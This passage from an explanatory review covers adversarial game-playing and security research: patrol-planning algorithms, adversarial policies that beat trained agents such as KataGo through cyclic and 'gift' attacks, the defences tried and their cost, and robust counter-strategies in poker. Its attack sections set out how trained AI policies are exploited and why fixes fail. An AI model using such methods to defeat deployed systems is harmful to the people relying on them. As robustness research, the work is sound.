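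Their algorithm, LIZARD, makes each patrol serve both purposes. It is a *bandit* method, named after slot machines, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. With 100 squares and ten possible levels of effort in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ complete patrol plans. Because the reward is the number of squares with a find, LIZARD can track each square and effort level separately, which leaves 1,000 averages to learn. For each one it calculates an optimistic limit,

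average reward + √(3 ln t / 2n),

where t is the number of days so far and n is the number of days on which rangers used that level of effort there. It then chooses the affordable plan with the highest total.

LIZARD applies evidence from one square to similar squares. On day 100, a square with finds on ten of 50 visits has a limit of 0.20 + 0.37 = 0.57. If an unvisited square is similar enough that its average can differ by at most 0.1, its limit is 0.67, so the algorithm gives it lower priority for exploration than it would without that evidence. LIZARD also assumes that more effort never reduces the chance of a find.

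Xu, Bondi and colleagues tested LIZARD only in simulation, starting from 50 days of records. One test, based on Srepok, had 100 squares and five ranger teams. On a scale where 0 is a fixed plan based on the 50 days of records and 100 is the best possible plan, LIZARD scored 75 after 200 days and 83 after 500. A bandit method that did not share evidence between similar squares scored 26 and 51. MINION, an earlier method designed for patrols, scored −18 and −14, so at both points it did worse than the fixed plan, which did no exploring.

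The simulated poachers never reacted to patrols. Each square had a fixed chance of a find at each level of effort, so the results give no evidence about deterrence or displacement. Both this system and PAWS also aim to maximise finds, so a patrol that frightened every poacher out of the park would score zero. An algorithm might respond by moving the rangers away, and the poachers could then return.

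### Why these programmes predict and plan

Model-free learning from whole patrol plans would be far too slow. In the earlier example with two plans, a policy-gradient method needed about 400 encounters for one reasonably reliable update. Rangers typically revise their patrol strategy every three months, so 400 trials would take about a century. LIZARD also learns rewards directly from experience, but it is practical only because it breaks each plan into squares and assumes that similar squares give similar rewards.

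A predictor gets much more from the same season because it receives a separate label for every square that rangers visited, rather than one total score. It can also apply what it learns on one riverbank to others. The planner does not have to learn where the patrol posts are or how far a team can travel in a day, because park staff already know. Staff can also check a risk map before anyone acts on it. Srepok's rangers recognised the model's seasonal shift in risk from north to south, and Kar and colleagues say the authorities would not have tested a model that nobody could interpret.

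Prediction still depends on poachers behaving roughly as they did before. Some parks have 20 years of records, but Kong and colleagues train on at most the latest three years, because changes in staffing, wildlife prices and land use make older records poor predictors. The records also lack the coverage that the theorem for fixed logs requires, since they contain little about how poachers would respond to patrols that rangers have never tried.

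## Experiments that attack trained agents

Patrol records show how poachers responded to past patrols, but with a trained program, researchers can look for responses that nobody has tried yet. They freeze the program, which they call the *victim*, and train a new opponent rewarded only for beating it, as Littman did with his soccer players. Researchers call the new opponent's policy an *adversarial policy*. The simulator stays the same, so the victim's losses come entirely from the change of opponent.

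### Overfitting to a training partner

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated robots in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. Policies trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating it but did badly against others, even those that had learned the same task by the same method from a different random starting point. Win rates rose and fell during training as each robot adapted to the other's latest change.

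Bansal and colleagues trained four two-legged sumo wrestlers that differed only in which past versions of their opponent they met in training. The wrestler that met only the latest version won 25% of its bouts against the other three and lost 53%. The wrestler that met versions from the more recent half of training won 63% and lost 17%. For four-legged robots, drawing opponents from the whole of training worked best, probably because even an untrained four-legged robot is hard to push over, while an untrained two-legged one falls within a few steps and its opponent learns nothing.

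### Winning without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the robots that Bansal's team had released. These victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could not see inside the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each contest. The 20 million steps exclude a search through 100 combinations of training settings. If every trial ran to full length, the search used at least 2 billion steps, more than any victim's own training.

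In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. An attacker playing as the blocker won 86% of the time without standing up or touching the runner. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this result, because a blocker that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time. To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner, which used the same policy but had its input for the blocker's position fixed at a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

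| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker helped the runner against a normal opponent but caused nearly all its losses to the attacker. The attacker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is useless, but a trained neural network may. An intruder in a computer network also controls part of what the defender observes, since each scan or login attempt can set off alerts.

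The attack was weaker in other contests. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the attacker beat two other victims only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controlled only 15 of the numbers that the victim observed, instead of 24. However, four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, and the comparison does not show how much each difference mattered.

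Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only on the attacker lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. A runner retrained on both did better, but the normal blocker still beat it 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers, which beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. The new attackers tripped the runner by lying in its path, which is closer to real blocking. The researchers hoped that after many rounds of retraining, opponents might eventually have to play properly to win.

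### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were clumsy, so more skilled agents might not have shared their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Much like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned by self-play and searches before each move. Each step of the search is called a *visit*. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

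The attacker also searched before moving, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. As the attacker's win rate rose, the researchers switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

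The first attacker exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not survive. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

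Because the first attack could be dismissed as a trick with the scoring rules, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The second attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, a defence that a human amateur would see, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

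This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players play each colour equally often, the equilibrium value is 0. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is then at least about 0.95, close to the exploitability of 1 for a player who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

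The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, notes that the test was imperfect because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a person's. Other novices also beat it after the researchers let the public play it online.

People could also use the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat four more leading programs.

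### Three defences and their cost

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round the victim trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved victim. For the other, they trained a new program with a *transformer*, a type of neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, which means it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and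 KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings.

The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the victim's visits per move in brackets. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing used to train the victim.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the victim's |
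|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Cyclic | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last attacker of the race | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, newly trained | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
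| Transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Wang's team estimated that the original attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table gives 10% because Tseng's team used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

None of the defences stopped freshly trained attackers, and most of the successful attacks were variants of the cyclic one. The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo then loses far more than the two stones. A human amateur could easily avoid all of these blunders.

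The defences did make attacks harder. The victim from the arms race beat every earlier attacker in the race, and the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games once the victim searched 4,096 positions a move. But the race also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the victim against them, which limited how many attacks the victim could learn from.

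The transformer's figure is the highest, at 467%, mainly because its own training was so short. The attacker started from the original cyclic attacker, which had already used about four times as much computing as the transformer. The extra training used about 73% as much computing as the transformer's own training, still a far larger share than for the other victims. The original attacker also won 2.5% of games against the transformer without any extra training, which is strong evidence that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability.

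Repairing an attack can take much less computing than strengthening the victim. KataGo's training between May 2023 and May 2024 took the equivalent of about 15,600 days on one standard graphics chip, most of it for ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues trained an existing attacker for about 290 more chip-days, after which it won 75% of games against the updated KataGo.

According to the KataGo project's website, self-play began switching to transformers in August 2026, and the new networks are stronger. The site has no report of a test against cyclic attacks, and Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect the switch to remove the weakness. KataGo's strength ratings could not show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks.

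A match in July 2026 shows how much more effective the attack is than ordinary skill. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，력克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. In the second game, Shin used a large opening pattern to shrink the open part of the board and protect his lead. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win by conventional play, while an expert using the cyclic attack could give an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

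Researchers have also looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not train an attacker but searches for situations that a policy handles badly. Defences for language models can look better than they are when the test attacks are too simple. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) concludes that only realistic, evolved attacks expose how brittle detectors are.

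### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play may not protect against such attacks, even though the learner always faces an opponent that is trying to win, because that opponent shares the learner's mistakes. If a program wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, its copy does too and does not attack the ring. The ring then survives, which appears to confirm the evaluation. Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one game in 1,000 and the copy attacks it in one of every 1,000 such games. Only one game in a million would then expose the mistake. KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games, so at those rates it would contain about 106 useful examples.

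Self-play also visits very few of the possible positions. At 150 moves a game, 106 million games contain about 16 billion positions, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷². A program therefore has to apply what it learned from familiar positions to new ones. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, a KataGo developer explained that rings are rare in self-play and that what the program learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. Rings also vary in size, in what lies inside them and in the condition of the surrounding groups. An attacker usually finds one or two weak variants and stops looking, so training against that attacker does not address many of the others.

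The gift attack probably has a different cause. The developer noted that the shape used in the attack is common in normal games, where the rule against repetition almost never matters. KataGo's network gives the same predictions for these positions under every version of the rule, so it seems to have learned that the rule is irrelevant.

Another problem is that strategies can beat one another in a cycle. Suppose a rock, paper, scissors program repeatedly learns the best response to its latest copy. It moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before, so the program appears to improve constantly, but its exploitability is 1 at every stage. An idealised form of self-play avoids this by responding to the average of all past versions, and mathematicians have proved that it converges to an equilibrium. The robots in the runner-and-blocker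 contest had trained against random older versions, which is a rough approximation of that method, but this did not help them against an attacker unlike any they had trained against.

That contest has its own cycle. The normal runner beats the normal blocker slightly more than half the time, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the attacker, and the attacker beats the normal runner, so no single rating of strength can rank the four. A similar cycle occurs in Go, where the cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is evidence against some researchers' earlier argument that such cycles fade in games like Go as players become more skilled. Training against a more varied population of opponents may help, but it takes more computing.

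### Attackers without unlimited practice

These attackers could play the victim as often as they liked, which a real adversary may not be able to do. Tseng's figures imply that the original cyclic attacker learned from about 136 million recorded positions. KataGo's own training run records about 50 positions a game, and at that rate the attacker played roughly 2.7 million games. An intruder who tried one attack on a company every minute would need about five years to make that many attempts, and the company would notice them. The Go attackers could also run KataGo's network on any position they chose. An intruder could not do this with a defender's policy running on machines the intruder doesn't control.

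The objection is strong if the intruder must learn everything on the target, but weaker if the intruder can practise elsewhere. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but as Wang pointed out in an online discussion, a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250. An attacker that loses to a weak amateur could win that often only by exploiting a flaw the programs share.

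A low success rate can also be enough outside Go. If each attempt on a network has a 3.5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most where the intruder loses little by failing and the defender changes nothing in response.

An attack trained against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, so a copy may have to resemble the real target closely for an automated attack to transfer. The human expert carried the attack over to new opponents much better than the program did. Having seen only game records, the expert beat a KataGo program run by someone else more than 90% of the time, and also beat Leela Zero. A person can understand the idea of the attack and adapt it to a new opponent, while the program kept predicting KataGo's replies whichever opponent it faced. However, the expert learned the idea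 from an attacker that had practised without limit, so somebody still needed access to a similar system at some point.

An adversary who cannot obtain a copy of the victim might try to build one from recorded behaviour. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trained a model to imitate the victim as part of its attack, which won or drew significantly more often than earlier methods. The recorded games were played against the attacker itself, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could learn entirely from a copy.

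In network defence, the easiest way for an intruder to get a copy of the trained defender may be to buy it. If a supplier sells the same defender to many companies, an intruder can buy one too, install it on a private network and practise against it unnoticed. The supplier cannot practise against the intruder in the same way. Companies could prevent this rehearsal by each training their own defender and keeping it private. But different teams built the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and all three had the same weakness, so separate training by similar methods may not produce defenders with different weaknesses.

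## Experiments on hedging against a wrong picture of the opponent

A defender usually knows something about its opponent. A company may have reports of how a particular group breaks into networks, and a park has its patrol records. A policy that makes full use of this knowledge does best if the knowledge is right, but can fail badly if it is wrong. An equilibrium policy avoids that risk by ignoring the knowledge. Researchers have tested several compromises, mostly in games small enough to measure both the gain and the risk.

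### How far to trust a model

Suppose a model built from past games predicts that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors will play rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round if the model is right, but loses 1 a round if the opponent always plays scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds earns an average of 1/6 a round if the model is right, and loses at most 1/3 a round on average against any opponent.

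*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a way to choose among such plans. It uses a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play anything, and the player cannot see which case applies. The player's equilibrium policy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*, and p expresses how much the player trusts the model. When p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

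An opponent who is free to play anything will choose whatever hurts the player most. In this example, the player therefore maximises

p × (gain if the model is right) − (1 − p) × (largest possible loss).

If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, the gain and the loss are both 0. Against this model, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25, so shifting a small probability ε from scissors to paper raises the gain by ε/2. It also raises the largest possible loss by ε. The shift is worthwhile if p/2 > 1 − p, that is, if p > 2/3. The player can then keep shifting probability until scissors has none, which leaves one third rock and two thirds paper.

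After that, the player can only move probability from rock to paper. Against the model, rock earns nothing and paper earns 1/4, so moving ε adds ε/4 to the gain. But it adds 2ε to the largest loss, because against scissors the player now loses rounds that rock would have won. The move is worthwhile only if p/4 is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p must be above 8/9.

| Trust in the model (p) | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Largest possible loss |
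|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The last step adds 1/12 to the gain and triples the possible loss. A simpler compromise is to play paper with probability 1/3 in each round and otherwise follow the equilibrium policy. The possible loss is again 1/3, but the gain is only 1/12, half that of the restricted response. Johanson and colleagues proved that, in general, no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response.

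### What happened in poker

They tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, so they computed their policies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same. They modelled seven poker programs, typically by watching each one play five million hands and counting how often it folded, called or raised in each situation. For each model they computed a plain best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing p so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 0.1 small bets per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 small bets per hand.

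They then played each response against the program it modelled, the six others and a program close to equilibrium. The table averages their results.

| Policy | Average winnings against the modelled program | Average winnings against the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the fitted model | 563 | −152 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 35 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 64 | 55 |

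The plain best responses lost 42 of 49 pairings with the wrong opponent. The program A60 was so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 a hand, nearly three times what a player could win from someone who always folds. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, but the near-equilibrium program beat it by 93. The restricted responses lost 12 of the 49 pairings, and never by more than 45.

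By the averages in the table, a restricted response beats equilibrium play if there is at least a 12% chance that the opponent is the modelled program. The plain best response becomes the better choice above 34%. Much of the best responses' success came from the models of A60 and another failed program, and without those two models the thresholds are 15% and 77%. Cautious use of a model can therefore be worthwhile even when the model is probably wrong, but a plain best response may need a model that is right most of the time. These figures assume that the alternative opponents resemble the other poker programs, none of which was looking for the response's weaknesses.

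Johanson and colleagues also tested a player that chose among four responses during a 1,000-hand match, favouring those that had won the most so far. They matched it against two programs by other developers, neither of which they had modelled. The player won more than the near-equilibrium program did when its four options were restricted responses, but it did poorly against both opponents when they were plain best responses.

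### Trusting the model only where there are records

Using a single value of p assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this works badly when few games have been observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed games of Orange, an overly aggressive program, increasing p made the restricted response easier to exploit and less successful against Orange itself.

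More records did not always help. A million games of Orange playing against itself were of no use, because they included none of the situations Orange normally avoids. The model treated Orange as always calling in those situations, and the response relied on this guess. The records had to come from games against a player who called and raised at random, which forced Orange into a wider range of positions. A company's incident log likewise lacks the situations its attackers normally avoid.

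Their solution, the *data-biased response*, sets the level of trust separately for each decision. Under one of their rules, trust rises in proportion to the number of observations until it reaches its maximum at ten. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of what intruders do after capturing a web server, two of what they do after capturing the database, and none involving the backups. With a maximum of 100%, its trust in its model would be 100% for the web server, 20% for the database and zero for the backups. Where trust is zero, the company would prepare for the worst the intruders could do.

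With this rule, the response did better against Orange as the number of records grew, and it did not overfit even with trust at its maximum. It also benefited somewhat from records of games Orange had played against itself. A version that gave full trust after a single observation still overfitted, so the guess about unseen situations was only part of the original problem.

With 100 or 1,000 observed games, the data-biased response gained very little over equilibrium play, although it was only slightly more exploitable. A company with one serious intrusion a week would need about two years to record 100, and a data-biased response built from those records would do little harm but gain almost nothing. The poker records were also more complete than most incident logs, because they showed both players' cards.

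### Training against a population

Developers can train a policy against many opponents instead of modelling one. They may store old versions of a learner in a pool, or run a league in which several learners with different aims play one another, as AlphaStar's developers did. A pool helps because a neural network can forget how to beat an old opponent when it learns to beat a new one. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) point out in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* that learning to beat a whole pool takes many samples. They instead add a new network for each new opponent, freeze the earlier ones, and use another network to select among them in each situation. This method reduced forgetting in three small games.

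A policy trained against a pool of opponents is prepared for those opponents and others that play similarly. PHANG-MAN trained against a pool of thirty, but this did not prepare it for the improved program that beat it in the AlphaDogfight final. A stricter test is to train a new attacker against the finished policy, as in the Go attacks, and measure how much practice it needs to win.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran this test in two small games. They trained a policy, the protagonist, against a population of n opponents that were all learning to beat it. The opponents differed only in their random starting points. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so the total training was n + 1 times the protagonist's own.

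The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid try to hit each other with beams of light. Protagonists trained for 25 million steps. On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating a policy trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating a protagonist trained with 80 opponents.

Training that population took 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion, steps. The defender trained for more than 130 extra steps for every extra step it forced on the attacker. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average. Self-play gave less predictable results. Some of its policies were easy to beat, while others resisted attack without any special training.

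In the other game, Simple Push, only one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to infer it from that player's movements. Attacks failed in the original version but succeeded once Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other any of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would have ignored them. Like the contorted blocker that made a simulated runner fall over, these attackers could win by confusing the victim. Training against two opponents largely solved the problem but required three times as much training as the protagonist itself received. Using 16 opponents worked no better.

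The amount of training needed therefore depends on the game, and nobody knows how it grows in complex games. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed may depend more on the number of broad strategies than on the number of possible situations. They also argue that the extra training is often tolerable because a defender can limit how often an attacker practises against it, but that argument fails if the attacker can buy a copy of the defender.

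### Adding one best response at a time

A more systematic method trains each new opponent to exploit the weaknesses that remain. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called theirs *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It keeps a list of policies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate games between every pair of policies and record the average results in a table.
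2. Treat the table as a one-step game and choose a mixture of policies for each side, for example the equilibrium mixture.
3. For each side, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the lists.

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose both lists start with only "always rock". The first new policy is "always paper". The equilibrium of the larger table is to play paper, so the next addition is "always scissors". With all three policies listed, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. Simple self-play would cycle through the three policies forever, but PSRO stops because it keeps the old policies and recalculates the mixture.

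If every new policy is an exact best response and each mixture is an equilibrium, the process ends at an equilibrium of the full two-player zero-sum game. The final mixture then protects against every opponent possible in the simulator. In the worst case, however, the lists must include every possible strategy, as they did here. Also, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the process can stop while a weakness remains.

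Equilibrium mixtures can also leave the new policies unprepared for situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every policy on the list at least a small probability of being the training opponent.

Training takes the most computation, because each side needs a complete training run in every round. Filling the table requires further games. With 50 policies a side, the table has 2,500 entries, and each entry needs enough games to average out luck. With more than two players, the curse of multiple agents also applies to this table.

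*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of training games by simulating games between the current mixtures once, then computing every side's new policy from the same fixed log. This brings back the coverage problem that Cui and Du identified. Making the players occasionally depart from their usual policies during recording helped most. In a small poker game, this version came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with a fraction of the training games. Adding an occasional ordinary training run brought it closer still.

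### Random and hostile variation

*Domain randomisation* takes less computation because it doesn't train a second learner. Developers choose a range for each uncertain feature of the simulator, such as friction or network delay, and draw new values for each training episode. They use it mainly to narrow the environment gap, but they can also vary an opponent's speed or preferred targets. The policy learns to do well on average over the range, so it can still do badly in rare cases.

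Suppose 1% of simulated intruders attack the backups, and guarding the backups saves 40 points in those episodes but loses 1 point in every episode. Guarding them then saves an average of 0.4 points per episode and loses 1, so the trained policy leaves them unguarded. A real intruder who discovers this can attack the backups every time.

*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces random variation with a second learner trained to choose disturbances that make the first one fail. For a walking robot, a disturbance could be a push of limited strength. The method aims to protect against the worst disturbance within the permitted limits, but the first learner may still overfit to that adversary. Czempin and Gleave report that Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by training against several adversaries at once, and that the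 resulting policies were less brittle than those from domain randomisation. The benefit levelled off at fairly small populations of adversaries, perhaps because disturbances offer fewer distinct strategies than a full opponent has.

Preparing for the worst case can also waste opportunities. Suppose park managers are choosing between two patrol plans and do not know whether poaching will be severe or moderate. The table shows how many animals would survive under each plan at each level of poaching.

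| Plan | Severe poaching | Moderate poaching | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 1 |

A planner that maximises the worst result chooses plan A, because 11 is more than 10. Compared with plan B, this saves one more animal if poaching is severe but loses 40 more if it is moderate. The *minimax regret* rule chooses plan B, because it compares each plan with the best available plan for the same conditions and selects the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

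### MIRROR and uncertain poachers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* applies this rule to patrols with an algorithm called MIRROR. Its simulated poachers respond to how attractive a square is, how heavily rangers patrolled it in the previous period, and how heavily they patrolled the squares around it. The planner knows each square's attractiveness only to within a range. At the default setting, the odds of an attack on a given square can vary by a factor of about 20 across that range. The planner tries to keep as many animals as possible alive over several months.

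MIRROR adapts the PSRO loop. One learner looks for a patrol policy that does well under the current mixture of possible poachers. The other looks for attractiveness values that maximise the regret of the rangers' current plan. It must also learn the best plan for those values, because calculating regret requires it.

In simulations of areas with 25 to 100 squares, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting tested, and its advantage grew as the planning period became longer. The other methods included a policy trained for the middle of each range and robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The latter was at a disadvantage because it normally maximises the worst-case result instead of minimising regret, but a version adapted to regret also did worse than MIRROR. The researchers consider 5 to 15 hours of computing reasonable for a park that plans its patrols once a month.

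The reported regret is probably too low, because the researchers calculated it using only the patrol policies and attractiveness values that the algorithms had found. A better policy or a worse set of values may exist. The simulated poachers may also have been too easy to deter. The default coefficient for past patrols was −5, while the estimates from Ugandan records ranged from −0.04 to −0.31. However, the two may measure patrol effort in different units.

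MIRROR protects against mistakes about how attractive each area is to poachers, as long as the true values lie within the chosen ranges. It assumes that the general form of their response to patrols is correct. No attractiveness values would make the model fit poachers who remembered last year's patrols or paid an informant.

### Adapting during play

A policy could also start with a rough idea of the opponent and correct it during the contest, provided a few encounters are enough. *L2E* ("learning to exploit"; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy to be easy to adjust. In training, the policy plays a few games against an opponent and is updated slightly. The method then scores the updated policy and changes the starting policy so that future updates work better.

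Two automatic procedures produce the training opponents. One searches for opponents that remain hard to beat after the policy has adapted to them. The other rewards opponents for behaving differently from those already found.

Wu and colleagues tested L2E in Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with a six-card deck. L2E updated its policy three times for each new opponent, using about 20 hands per update. After these updates, its average return was 1.34 against an opponent that always called. A method that fitted an explicit model of the opponent to the new hands, then computed a best response, averaged −0.01. L2E also did better against an opponent that bet according to the strength of its hand, averaging 0.38 compared with −0.13 for the other method.

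Sixty encounters is very few by the standards of reinforcement learning, but a company with one serious intrusion a week would need about 14 months to collect them, and its intruders would have to keep the same policy throughout. L2E also did worse than a general method for fast adaptation against an opponent that played at random, scoring 0.42 to the other method's 1.27.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, avoid updates during play. Their program is a transformer that reads the match history, including how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different circumstances. They first trained it to predict opponents' actions, then to shift from equilibrium play towards a best response. They encouraged this shift more strongly against weaker training opponents.

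StratFormer played 12 opponents in Leduc hold'em, and its winnings were compared with those of an equilibrium player dealt the same cards. It won more than the equilibrium player against eight of the 12, and its average gain across all 12 was 0.106 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting). Most of this came from one very aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is 0.041. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer won 0.171 less than the equilibrium player, probably because it bluffed too much.

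Each result comes from only three trials. After a standard correction for the small sample, five of the gains and the loss to the frequent caller are still clearly larger than chance would explain.

Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. This result can't show that StratFormer stays nearly safe, although Caen and colleagues take it as evidence of that. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing paper breaks even with an equilibrium player but loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. A proper test would train an attacker against StratFormer and let it choose its early moves to mislead the program. An intruder might similarly make clumsy email attacks for a month, then switch to stolen passwords once the defender has adjusted. Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

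### Opponents outside the set

Even an exact equilibrium policy protects only against moves the designers included. Some people play rock, paper, scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against an opponent who always plays the well, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability loses two rounds in three and wins the rest, for an average loss of 1/3 per round.

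Restricted and data-biased responses have the same limit, because the "free" opponent they prepare for can choose freely only within the game as written. PSRO can discover strategies that its designers never thought of, but it must build them from the simulator's actions. MIRROR searches only the ranges it is given, and the members of a population that differ only in their random starting points may all fail to learn the same strategy. The Go programs trained against cyclic attacks had this problem when new attackers found further variants.

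Adaptation is a partial solution, since a player who keeps losing to the well could move towards paper even if it had never seen the well before. But Wu and colleagues showed fast adaptation only in games whose moves the policy already knew, and the policy adapted quickly because it had practised against generated opponents. Their experiments do not show how many encounters the policy would need to adapt to an opponent with a new move.

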